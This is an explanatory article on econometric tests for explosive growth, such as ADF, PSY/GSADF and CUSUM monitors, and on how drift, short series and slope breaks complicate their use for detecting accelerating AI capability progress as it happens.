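# Statistical tests for detecting superexponential growth in AI capabilities as it happens

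## Growth that speeds up, and what it means to detect it

Tests for superexponential growth check whether a quantity is growing at a steady percentage rate or at a rate that keeps rising. Econometricians developed the best known of them for asset prices, because a price that departs sharply from its usual behaviour may be a speculative bubble. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, Phillips, Shi and Yu recommended that central banks and regulators run such tests on data as they arrive, as a warning system. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) want a similar warning. Many of them expect AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, so that each advance helps produce the next, and an early alarm would give companies and governments some time to react.

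The matter became less hypothetical in November 2026, when the evaluation nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the unpublished evidence allowed more than one plausible interpretation. The estimate also doesn't establish whether the pace doubled once or will keep rising. If it keeps rising, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

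### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. It grows superexponentially when the percentage keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so that the curve heads for infinity at a definite date. Three series that all start at 100 show the difference:

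| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 20% every month | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 |
| Superexponential: 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 |
| Hyperbolic: 600 divided by months left until month 6 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 |

After three months the exponential and superexponential series have almost the same value, so the level alone is a poor way to tell them apart. The difference is easier to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. In natural logarithms, the exponential series gains 0.18 every month and plots as a straight line. The superexponential series gains 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.41 in successive months, so its line bends upward. The hyperbolic series also bends upward, with gains of 0.18, 0.22, 0.29, 0.41 and 0.69, and becomes vertical at month six.

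The series with growth of 10%, 20% and 30% extends an example from Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Economists often model self-improving AI with the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is capability and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Growth is exponential when r equals one and hyperbolic when r is above one, so every superexponential path in this model ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. If dA/dt = k·A·log(A), the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows much faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord also notes that each round of improvement takes time, and that a true asymptote would require the length of a round to shrink towards zero fast enough.

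A test for superexponential growth tries only to detect an upward bend in the data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives hyperbolic growth as an example of what AI that improves AI might produce, but an upward bend is no evidence for a hyperbola in particular. Whether a growth path has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, and Ord concludes that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the equation.

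*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines superexponential growth differently, as growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration of the raw quantity is increasing. Ordinary exponential growth meets that definition, since every derivative of a growing exponential is positive. A detector built on it could therefore flag ordinary exponential growth as superexponential.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess computers, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential in that underlying measure. Several indices of AI capability are like Elo in that steady progress already appears as a straight line, so analysts look for an upward bend in the index without taking its logarithm.

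### A jump, a slope break and continuing acceleration

Suppose a logged series has gained 0.10 a month for years and then gains 0.20 in one month. The extra gain could come from a jump (a one-off rise in level), a slope break (a single change to a faster steady rate) or continuing acceleration, and that month's data would look the same in all three cases. The difference appears in the next two gains, which will be 0.10 and 0.10 after a jump, 0.20 and 0.20 after a slope break, and perhaps 0.30 and 0.40 under continuing acceleration.

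A real series can combine a jump with a slope break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. A pair of straight lines described those three best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data about as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

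A takeoff here means a period in which AI progress becomes much faster, chiefly because AI does AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) has a toy model that helps show what shape a takeoff would have. A fixed stock of computers runs AI researchers, who write papers. Enough papers double the efficiency of the software, and the same computers can then run twice as many researchers. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last.

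If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5 months, and later ones less and less, so infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. If each needs exactly twice as many, every doubling takes 2 months and growth is exponential. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on whether research gets harder faster than the research workforce grows.

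A self-reinforcing takeoff would therefore show up as continuing acceleration, at least for a time. Ord finds it plausible that the acceleration would end once the rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter. In that case, capability would grow exponentially at a human pace, then superexponentially, then exponentially again at a much faster rate, before finally leveling off. Over a long enough timescale, the path before it levels off would look like a slope break with a gradual transition.

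Growth can speed up sharply at first even if it later slows. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI takes over all software research when efficiency is doubling every month, compared with an estimated every six months in 2025. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software capacity still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year. An analyst who saw only the beginning could easily mistake this for the explosive case. A slope break can also be harmful without further acceleration. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

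### Random walks and explosive roots

Tests for explosive prices rest on a simple equation:

x(t) = a + b·x(t−1) + noise

The value in each period is a constant a, plus b times the previous value, plus a random shock. The coefficient b determines whether the effect of a shock fades, persists or grows. If b is 0.9, a shock of 10 units fades to 3.5 after ten periods. If b is one, it stays at 10 permanently. The series is then a random walk, which has a unit root, and a is its drift, or average step per period. If b is 1.05, the same shock grows to 16 after ten periods and 27 after twenty, and the series has an explosive root.

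Subtracting the previous value from both sides gives a form that is easier to test:

x(t) − x(t−1) = a + (b − 1)·x(t−1) + noise

If b is above one, steps get larger as the level rises, whereas if b is one, the size of the next step doesn't depend on the current level. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (Skrobotov, 2022) reviews a large family of tests based on this kind of regression. Their null hypothesis is that b = 1, and the alternative is that b is above one in at least part of the sample. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) similarly estimates b for an asset price and treats a confidence interval entirely above one as evidence of explosive behaviour.

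The meaning of an explosive root depends on whether x is a raw quantity or its logarithm. If x is the raw quantity, with a = 0, b = 1.05 and no noise, the series runs 100, 105, 110.25, which is plain exponential growth. If x is the logarithm, plain exponential growth becomes a random walk with drift, and an explosive root means that the percentage growth rate rises with the level. This is the noisy counterpart of Ord's equation with A·log(A), and it is one of several forms of superexponential growth. For example, no single value of b fits the whole series with growth of 10%, 20% and 30%, though a test might still detect the acceleration.

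### False alarms, missed alarms and late ones

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which the analyst rejects only if there is strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that growth has not accelerated. The false positive rate is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that it raises an alarm when growth has accelerated, and it depends on the size of the acceleration, the noise and the amount of data. For a test that runs as events unfold, the detection delay also matters. This is the time between the start of the acceleration and the alarm.

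Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay and raises power, but it also causes more false alarms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled its pace. Under moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulated histories in which nothing had changed. With that many false alarms, the method is useful for little beyond prompting a closer look, which is roughly how Ho and colleagues recommend using it.

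Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who runs a test every month with a 5% false positive rate would, if the months were independent, have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Because the tests use overlapping data, the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Methods for live monitoring therefore control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Horváth and Trapani (2023), in *Real-time monitoring with RCA models*, estimate b on an initial stretch of data assumed to be free of change. They then forecast each new observation, keep a running total of weighted forecast errors, and declare a change when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time. They set the boundary so that, in large samples, the chance of any false alarm during the whole period stays at a chosen level.

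### Why the end of the data is the hardest place to look

An analyst trying to detect an acceleration as it happens has a long record of the old trend but only a few recent points that may belong to a new one, without the later data that would be available in hindsight.

A recent increase in growth is hard to detect because few observations follow it. Suppose the monthly gain in a logged series rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and single observations scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.10. A line fitted to the first three monthly points after the change has a slope with a standard error of about 0.07, so the true increase of 0.10 is hard to distinguish from noise. The standard error falls to 0.024 with six points and 0.008 with twelve. These figures apply only if shocks are temporary. If shocks are permanent, as in a random walk, averaging the monthly steps reduces the standard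 error more slowly, from 0.058 after three months to 0.029 after twelve. An analyst following events as they happen also does not know when the new trend began, or whether there is one.

Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, represented about six months of progress in two months on the company's own capability index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed four possible explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat, general skills that would keep progress on such tasks accelerating, and a feedback loop from AI doing AI research. Todd leaned towards the first two but could not rule out the others, because a single data point barely changes the estimate of a trend.

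Extrapolating a slowdown is just as fragile, because curves that agree closely over the observed years can diverge right after the last data point. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted S-shaped curves to METR's type of data and projected that capabilities would level off in the near future, while METR's own model had them rising ever faster. Nine months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

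### From asset prices to AI

Ho and colleagues called their own detection method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggested that time-series statistics might offer something more reliable. An obvious candidate is the PSY procedure of Phillips, Shi and Yu, which runs regressions like the one above over many windows of data. Can such tests, which were built for asset prices, detect acceleration in AI data series in time?

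Such a test would have to handle three kinds of series. Benchmark series measure how well models do on set tasks. They include METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Compute series measure how many arithmetic operations developers use to train their models. Economic series cover output and revenue. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

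None of these looks much like a share price, which is recorded every working day and can fall as well as rise. Analysts of AI usually work with a frontier series, the best result any model has achieved by each date. It cannot fall, and it rises only when somebody releases a record-breaking model. Most of these series were also growing exponentially long before anyone suspected an acceleration. They are short, too. On one of its four measures, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which gives a test little power to detect a break.

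## How the tests for explosive asset prices work

The tests for explosive prices grew out of a theory of what a share is worth. In the present-value model, investors pay for a share what they expect to get out of it, which is the next dividend plus the price at which they can then sell, both discounted at an interest rate R:

P(t) = E[P(t+1) + D(t+1)] / (1 + R)

The next buyer values the share in the same way, and so does the buyer after that. Substituting the equation into itself over and over replaces each resale price with later dividends, until the price equals the discounted value of all expected dividends. Economists call this the fundamental value. It isn't the only solution, however. The price can also contain an extra component B, which economists call a rational bubble, provided that

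E[B(t+1)] = (1 + R)·B(t)

Suppose a buyer pays $10 more than the fundamental value when R is 5%. The extra $10 earns no dividends, so the buyer must expect to resell it for $10.50, and the next buyer must expect to resell it for about $11.03. The bubble therefore grows at rate R. Dividends must grow more slowly than R in the long run, or their discounted sum would be infinite. A bubble that survives therefore makes up a growing share of the price.

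The standard model treats fundamentals as a random walk, so a price has a unit root without a bubble and an explosive root with one. The same holds in logarithms. In the version that Skrobotov sets out, the gap between the log price and the log fundamental value grows each period by a percentage roughly equal to the dividend yield, so a yield of 4% gives a growth factor b of about 1.04.

An explosive price doesn't prove that there is a bubble, since the fundamentals may be explosive too. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a 2026 paper on AI shares, warns that this is especially likely in young technologies. Economists usually deal with this by testing dividends separately and inferring a bubble only if the price is explosive and the dividends aren't, or by testing the ratio of price to dividends. This isn't a problem for an analyst of AI progress, who is looking for explosive fundamentals. But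 testing the ratio also removes the ordinary growth that prices and dividends share, and the analyst can't do this because a capability index has no dividends.

### The ADF regression

The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test takes the earlier regression of a series' change on its previous level and adds some recent changes:

Δy(t) = α + β·y(t−1) + ψ₁·Δy(t−1) + … + ψₖ·Δy(t−k) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change in y from one period to the next, ε(t) is noise, and β equals b − 1. The test is called "augmented" because the regression also includes recent changes, with coefficients ψ, to account for short-lived momentum that could otherwise look like an effect of the level.

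A series without noise shows what β measures. The series 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31 has changes of 1, 1.1 and 1.21. The first change starts from a level of 0, the second from 1 and the third from 2.1, so every change equals 1 + 0.1 × level. The positive slope of 0.1 means that b is 1.1, an explosive root. Two similar series have a slope of zero and a negative slope:

| Series | Changes | Rule | b |
|---|---|---|---|
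| 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31 | 1, 1.1, 1.21 | 1 + 0.1 × level | 1.1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0 × level | 1.0 |
| 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1 − 0.1 × level | 0.9 |

In real data the points scatter around the line. The ADF statistic is the estimated β divided by its standard error, so it is large when the slope is positive and precisely estimated. The test for explosive behaviour uses the right tail, rejecting the null hypothesis that β = 0 when the statistic is large enough. Economists more often use the left tail, where a strongly negative statistic is evidence that shocks fade.

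The threshold for the right tail is low. For an ordinary regression slope, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a statistic of about 1.64. For an ADF regression on 159 observations, *Unit root tests for explosive behaviour* (Baum and Otero, 2020) gives a threshold of 0.02. The threshold is so low because the estimated slope usually comes out negative when the series is really a random walk. Any stretch of a random walk has highs and lows, and its moves away from them look like a pull towards the average, so even a slope just above zero is unusual.

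### Searching over windows

An explosive episode may take up only a small part of a long series, and one regression over the whole series can easily miss it. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, used a sequence of regressions, now known as the sup ADF or SADF test:

1. Choose a minimum window, such as the first 10% of the observations.
2. Compute the ADF statistic over that window.
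3. Add the next observation and compute the statistic again, and continue until the window covers the whole series.
4. Take the largest of these statistics (the supremum, hence "sup") and compare it with a threshold.

Every window starts at the first observation, which makes explosive growth harder to detect if the series has already been through a boom and a crash. For example, the series 100, 110, 121, 133.1, 100, 100, 100, 110, 121, 133.1 grows by 10% a period, crashes, stays flat and then repeats the same growth. A regression over the last four values gives a slope of exactly 0.1. Over all ten values the slope is −0.61, because the crash from the highest level looks like a strong pull back towards the average. The second episode is just as explosive as the first, but the regression can't detect it while the crash remains in the window.

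The PSY procedure, which Phillips and colleagues published in 2015, solves this by varying the start of the window as well as the end. With ten observations and a minimum window of six, it uses these windows:

| Latest observation | Windows |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 1–7, 2–7 |
| 8 | 1–8, 2–8, 3–8 |
| 9 | 1–9, 2–9, 3–9, 4–9 |
| 10 | 1–10, 2–10, 3–10, 4–10, 5–10 |

The sup ADF test uses only the first window in each row. The backward sup ADF statistic (BSADF) is the largest ADF statistic in a row, so there is one for each date. The generalised sup ADF statistic (GSADF) is the largest in the whole table, and it tests whether the series was explosive at any time. An analyst following a series live needs the newest BSADF, which tests whether the series is explosive now.

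The minimum window, as a share of the T observations, is

r0 = 0.01 + 1.8/√T

For 1,680 monthly observations, or 140 years, r0 is 0.054, which gives a window of about 90 months. In an earlier draft, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, the authors had used 36 months for a series of the same length. Under the formula, longer series need larger windows, though the windows take up a smaller share of the data:

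| Observations (T) | r0 | Minimum window |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 40 |
| 1,680 | 0.054 | 90 |

The minimum window limits live detection. The procedure can't raise an alarm until it has that many observations. And if an episode has lasted less time than the minimum window, every regression that includes it also includes older data from the normal period, which weaken the signal. With 100 monthly observations, for example, no window can cover only the first year of an acceleration.

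### Simulated thresholds

The maximum of many statistics tends to be higher than a single statistic, even if nothing unusual has happened. With 1,680 observations and a minimum window of 90, the sup ADF test takes the largest statistic from 1,591 regressions, and GSADF takes the largest from about 1.27 million. Standard critical values don't apply to these maximums, so econometricians simulate thousands of random walks without any explosive episode, compute the test statistic for each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

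The thresholds rise with the number of windows the test searches. For series of 400 observations and a minimum window of 10%, Phillips and colleagues found 5% thresholds of 1.50 for SADF and 2.21 for GSADF. With a minimum window of 40%, which leaves far fewer windows, the thresholds fall to 1.10 and 1.55. A smaller minimum window lets the test isolate a younger episode, but the episode must be more pronounced to count as significant.

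Baum and Otero work through an example with British house prices, using 161 quarterly observations from 1975 to 2015 and a minimum window of 24 quarters:

| Test | Statistic | 5% threshold from random walks | 5% threshold from the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ADF regression on the whole series | −0.091 | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| SADF | 2.938 | 1.369 | 2.941 |
| GSADF | 4.063 | 2.114 | 3.905 |

The single regression finds no explosive growth, while SADF and GSADF are far above the thresholds from simulated random walks. The last column comes from a bootstrap, which builds artificial series from the data's own shocks. Economists use it because changing volatility can cause false alarms. With these stricter thresholds, GSADF is still significant at the 5% level, but SADF narrowly misses it. The evidence for an explosive episode in this series is good, but much weaker than the third column suggests.

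These thresholds don't account for repeated testing, so live monitoring needs a further adjustment. Skrobotov describes a bootstrap by Phillips and Shi that makes this adjustment. It generates artificial series without explosive episodes, computes BSADF at every date in a chosen control period, and records the highest value from each series. The threshold is the level that 5% of these highest values exceed. Phillips and Shi used a control period of 24 months, so an analyst who tests every month for two years should have roughly a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in that time.

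### How the procedure dates an episode

The PSY procedure dates the start of an episode to the first observation at which BSADF exceeds its threshold, and the end to the first later observation at which BSADF falls below it. An episode must last at least δ·log(T) observations, which excludes brief blips. The analyst chooses δ to suit the frequency of the data. With a natural logarithm and a δ of one, the minimum is about five quarters for the British house prices and about seven months for a monthly series of 1,680 observations. With a δ of two and 360 monthly observations, the minimum is about a year.

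This rule uses the date of the alarm as the estimated start of an episode. The procedure does not check whether growth had already changed some months earlier, and in simulations that Skrobotov reviews, it often dated the start too late. The minimum duration can add to the delay, because an analyst can't be sure that an episode qualifies until it has lasted long enough.

The dates also depend on the frequency of the data. Monschang and Wilfling (2021), in *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test*, found this for both of the BSADF-based dating procedures they compared on 45 years of share prices. In their simulations, the procedure with the more accurate dates also frequently reported bubbles that didn't exist.

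### Other detectors

The PSY procedure is the best known of these methods, but it isn't always the most powerful. Homm and Breitung (2010), in *Testing for Speculative Bubbles in Stock Markets*, compared several tests on simulated series that change once from a random walk to explosive growth. A Chow-type structural break test had the highest power. For each possible break date, it assumes the earlier data are a random walk (β = 0) and estimates β only from the later data. The test statistic is the largest t-ratio over all the dates. The sup ADF test instead estimates β from a window that mixes normal and explosive data.

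The better test depends on the history of the series. According to Phillips and colleagues, Homm and Breitung found the sup ADF test the most powerful for series with several bubbles. Later work reviewed by Skrobotov found that the Chow-type test beats the sup ADF test when the explosive episode is still going on at the end of the data. An acceleration in AI would be an unfinished episode of this kind, and AI capability series have no history of crashes, so the Chow-type test looks like the better match. However, it is designed to be run once and doesn't by itself control false alarms in repeated use.

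Homm and Breitung proposed a CUSUM ("cumulative sum") detector for repeated use. It adds up all the changes since monitoring began and divides the total by the typical size of a change. It raises an alarm when the result crosses a boundary, which widens over time because a random walk wanders further the longer it runs. The forecast-error monitor of Horváth and Trapani works similarly.

*Real-Time Monitoring for Explosive Financial Bubbles* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) points out that the CUSUM boundary controls false alarms only under certain conditions. Boundaries from large-sample theory are too conservative, so Homm and Breitung recommend simulating them from random walks with normally distributed shocks. In short series, shocks with another distribution could change the false alarm rate. The method also assumes that successive shocks are uncorrelated and have constant volatility.

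Kurozumi, as summarised by Skrobotov, found that CUSUM detectors raised the alarm sooner than ADF-type detectors when a bubble began early in the monitoring period, and performed better if the bubble was also short. ADF-type detectors did better, at least in large-sample theory, when the root was further above one. Kurozumi suggested running both and raising an alarm if either crosses its threshold, with the thresholds set higher because using two detectors increases the chance of a false alarm.

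Astill and colleagues offer a simpler way to control false alarms. Their method computes a statistic from the changes in a short window, often ten observations, giving the most recent changes the most weight. It does this for every window in a training period that the analyst assumes to be normal, then for each new window as data arrive. The alarm goes off when a new value exceeds the highest value from training. If nothing has changed, the highest value across both periods is equally likely to occur in any window, so the chance of a false alarm is the share of windows in the monitoring period.

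This makes it easy to calculate how much data the test needs. With 100 months of training data and ten-month windows, there are 90 training values. A year of monitoring adds 12 more, so the chance of a false alarm is 12 in 102, or about 12%. Lowering that to 5% would take 228 training values, which requires almost twenty years of monthly data, and few AI series are anywhere near that long.

### Dating with hindsight

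When speed doesn't matter, least-squares methods are usually more accurate for dating the start of an episode. Harvey, Leybourne and Sollis proposed the best-known version in 2017. It divides the series into regimes, such as a random walk, an explosive phase, a collapse and another random walk. It then tries every admissible combination of dates for these regimes and selects the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

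The analyst usually doesn't know in advance which regimes the series contains, so Harvey and co-authors fit four models. In one, the explosive phase continues to the end of the data. In the others, it is followed by a random walk, by a collapse that lasts to the end of the data, or by a collapse and then a random walk. They choose among the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Skrobotov stresses that the method should follow a test such as GSADF, because it assumes an explosive episode occurred and only estimates its dates. In simulations, the method often dated bubbles more accurately than the PSY procedure.

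Kejriwal, Nguyen and Perron (2024) proved in *An Improved Procedure for Retrospectively Dating the Emergence and Collapse of Bubbles* that if a bubble collapses in a single period, the standard least-squares estimate of its start converges on the date of the crash. The drop is so large that the best fit uses the flexible "explosive" regime to absorb it. Leaving the error at the crash date out of the sum of squared errors solves the problem. A frontier series in AI can't fall, so this failure shouldn't arise there, and the relevant model would be one where the explosive phase continues to the end of the data.

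### What the limit theory guarantees

The mathematical case for the PSY procedure rests on limit theory, which describes how the procedure behaves as the number of observations goes to infinity. In a companion paper, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) proved that the procedure dates episodes consistently, meaning that the estimated start and end, measured as fractions of the sample, converge on the true ones. This holds even if there are several episodes.

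The proof concerns mildly explosive episodes, in which the root is

b = 1 + c/T^α

with c above zero and α between zero and one. The root gets closer to one as the sample grows, but so slowly that the explosive part still comes to dominate the noise. With c = 1 and α = 0.6, an episode that takes up a tenth of the sample would look like this:

| Observations (T) | Root (b) | Growth of a deviation during the episode |
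|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.063 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,680 | 1.012 | 7-fold |
| 10,000 | 1.004 | 53-fold |

The episode is unmistakable in the largest sample because it lasts for 1,000 observations, even though the root is barely above one. In the smallest sample it lasts for only ten observations, and a deviation less than doubles in that time.

The theory also explains why the original dating rule of Phillips, Wu and Yu, which starts every window at the first observation, works poorly when there is more than one bubble. The rule dates the first bubble consistently, but it misses a second bubble that is shorter than the first and detects a longer one late, by the length of the first. For example, after a first bubble of 24 months, it would detect a 36-month second bubble only when 12 months of it were left.

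Consistency is of limited use for monitoring a series live, because it concerns the error as a fraction of the sample, which can shrink while the error in months grows. A delay of 20 months is 10% of a 200-month sample, but a delay of 100 months is only 1% of a 10,000-month sample. The theory also assumes that the episode lengthens along with the sample, whereas an early warning has to rely on its first few observations.

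The first episode must also begin after the first minimum window, since otherwise there is no normal period to compare it with. The threshold must rise slowly but without limit as the sample grows, so that false alarms eventually vanish. In practice, analysts usually keep the significance level at 5%, so false alarms persist however long the series is.

The condition that matters most for AI is that drift be negligible next to the shocks. Phillips and colleagues build this into their null hypothesis, which is a random walk. When they simulate their thresholds, they set the drift so low that it adds up to one unit over the whole sample. With shocks of typical size one, a random walk of 1,680 observations would wander about 41 units from its starting point. By contrast, in a logged AI series with drift of 0.10 a month and monthly shocks of the same typical size, drift would raise the series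 by 10 after 100 months, while the shocks would move it by only about 1.

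## Using the tests on series that already grow exponentially

An analyst has to take logarithms of AI data before running any of these tests, except with indices such as the ECI. Plain exponential growth already has an explosive root in raw units, so a test on raw training compute or raw revenue would indicate explosive growth even if the series had grown at a constant rate for a decade. In logarithms, steady exponential growth becomes a random walk with drift.

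Share prices drift too, but slowly. Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola (2023), in *Rational Bubbles*, simulated share prices based on the dividends of large American companies, with a drift of 0.001 a month and typical shocks of 0.01. In a logged AI series, drift can easily be as large as the shocks, which is enough to make the usual thresholds badly wrong.

### How drift causes false alarms

In a random walk without drift, the estimated ADF slope is usually negative. With large drift, the level rises almost linearly with time, so regressing the changes on the level amounts to checking whether later changes are larger than earlier ones. If growth is steady, later changes are as likely to be smaller as larger, so the estimated slope is positive about half the time.

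*Asymptotic normality, when regressors have a unit root* (West, 1988) showed that estimates from a regression on a single variable of this kind follow a normal distribution in large samples. *Specification Sensitivity in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Explosive Behaviour* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2014) showed that, as a consequence, the ADF statistic in explosive-root tests is standard normal when drift dominates. The statistics package Stata has an option for this case that compares the statistic with the ordinary t distribution.

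The usual 5% threshold for a single ADF test with an intercept and no trend is about −0.07 in very large samples, and was 0.02 in Baum and Otero's example with 159 observations. A standard normal variable exceeds −0.07 with probability 53% and 0.02 with probability 49%. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would therefore give one about half the time on a steadily growing series.

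The PSY procedure has higher thresholds because it searches over many windows, but they also assume negligible drift. Caravello and colleagues ran its GSADF test on artificial logged prices that never had an explosive episode. With thresholds meant to give 5% false positives, they found these rates:

| Drift as a share of a typical shock | 100 observations | 400 observations | 800 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
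| 0.1 | 7% | 15% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 36% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 76% | 89% |

More data makes the problem worse. Drift grows in proportion to time, while the cumulative effect of random shocks grows only with the square root of time, so drift eventually dominates in any series that has it. An AI series whose drift is as large as its shocks lies well beyond the bottom row of the table.

Drift also causes false alarms in Homm and Breitung's CUSUM detector, which adds up all changes since monitoring began. If the monthly drift is as large as a typical shock, steady growth raises the total by about the size of one shock each month, so it soon crosses any boundary that widens roughly with the square root of time. Subtracting the average growth of an earlier period from each change fixes this. The method of Astill and colleagues doesn't need this correction, because a constant drift affects the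 training and monitoring windows equally.

### Correcting for drift

The most direct remedy is to simulate the thresholds from random walks with drift. *A note on the distribution of the least squares estimator* (Haldrup and Hylleberg, 1995) introduced "local drift" to connect the theory for series with drift to the theory for series without it. Phillips and colleagues use a drift of this kind, which shrinks as the sample grows. By varying how fast it shrinks, they cover the range from negligible to dominant drift.

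The table below gives their sup ADF thresholds for 100 observations and a minimum window of 40%. The last column gives the power to detect an explosive episode lasting ten observations, with a root of about 1.06.

| Drift assumed for the threshold, as a share of a typical shock | 5% threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1.20 | 51% |
| 0.16 | 1.57 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 2.22 | 22% |
| 1.00 | 2.62 | 13% |

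The simulated series are the same in every row and have little drift themselves, so the fall in power comes entirely from the stricter thresholds. The loss is much larger for short episodes, which a test must detect to give an early warning. With 200 observations, going from the most lenient to the strictest threshold cuts power from 57% to 21% if the episode lasts 20 observations, but only from 89% to 78% if it lasts 40.

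Phillips and colleagues recommend the thresholds for negligible drift. Their sup ADF statistic for the logged Nasdaq index was 2.56, above the 1.54 threshold for negligible drift and below the 2.92 threshold for dominant drift. They dismissed the dominant-drift threshold because the model behind it implied an average return of 100%. That is a good reason when the series is a share price. But the threshold depends on the size of the drift relative to the shocks, and AI series commonly have ratios far too high to be plausible for a share index.

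The threshold for dominant drift is too strict to use on every series. For the GSADF test with a minimum window of 10%, Caravello and colleagues put that threshold at 4.10, compared with the 2.21 that Phillips, Shi and Yu found for a series of 400 observations with negligible drift. On series with a drift of only a tenth of a typical shock, thresholds of this kind produced almost no false alarms, when the intended rate was 5%. A test that strict will also miss many real episodes.

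A bootstrap can fit the threshold to the series being tested. Caravello and colleagues estimate the drift from the data, generate 1,000 artificial series with that drift and with shocks based on those in the data, and take the threshold from these series. With 100 observations and a drift one-tenth the size of a shock, the GSADF test raised false alarms in 0.9% of cases instead of the intended 5%. They brought the rate up to 3.3% by adding a second round, which bootstraps each artificial series 500 more times to measure and correct the error in the first. This works reasonably well, but it requires running the procedure on half a million series to get one threshold.

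Another remedy is to add a time trend to the ADF regression, so that only movements around the trend affect the estimated slope. Phillips and colleagues advise against this because a time trend combined with an explosive root implies a smooth, accelerating path, which they consider unrealistic for prices. That objection is weaker for AI, because a takeoff might follow such a path.

A worse problem is that the trend term can absorb the acceleration. Take the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, whose changes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary ADF regression gives a slope of 0.38 on the level, with a t-value of about 7. Adding a trend term reduces that slope to zero, because time alone explains the changes perfectly. A test with a trend term would therefore miss growth whose rate rises by the same amount every period, one of the simplest forms of superexponential growth.

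An analyst could instead run the test on the growth rates, which have no drift if growth is steady. An explosive root would still be detectable, since changes of 1, 1.1 and 1.21 also grow by 10% a step. But when growth is steady, an unusually high growth rate tends to be followed by a lower one, unlike in a random walk, so the ADF slope is near −1. With 20 independent growth rates, the statistic would be around −4.5, and an acceleration would have to be strong enough to raise it above the threshold. This version would hardly ever raise a false alarm, but would have little power early in an acceleration.

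### A slope break can look explosive

Even with a correct threshold, an alarm doesn't establish that growth is still accelerating. The series 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 has a single slope break and no noise:

| Level before the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The growth rate is steady, doubles once and is then steady again. Regressing the change on the level gives a slope of 0.18 (t = 3.1), which would mean an explosive root of 1.18. The line fitted to the six points slopes upward because the larger changes come later, when the level is higher.

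Waiting for more data doesn't help much. If the changes stay at 2 for six more periods, the slope falls to 0.05, but the t-value is still about 3.0. The slope is zero in any window that starts after the break, but the PSY procedure takes the largest statistic over all starting points, so the windows that span the break determine the result.

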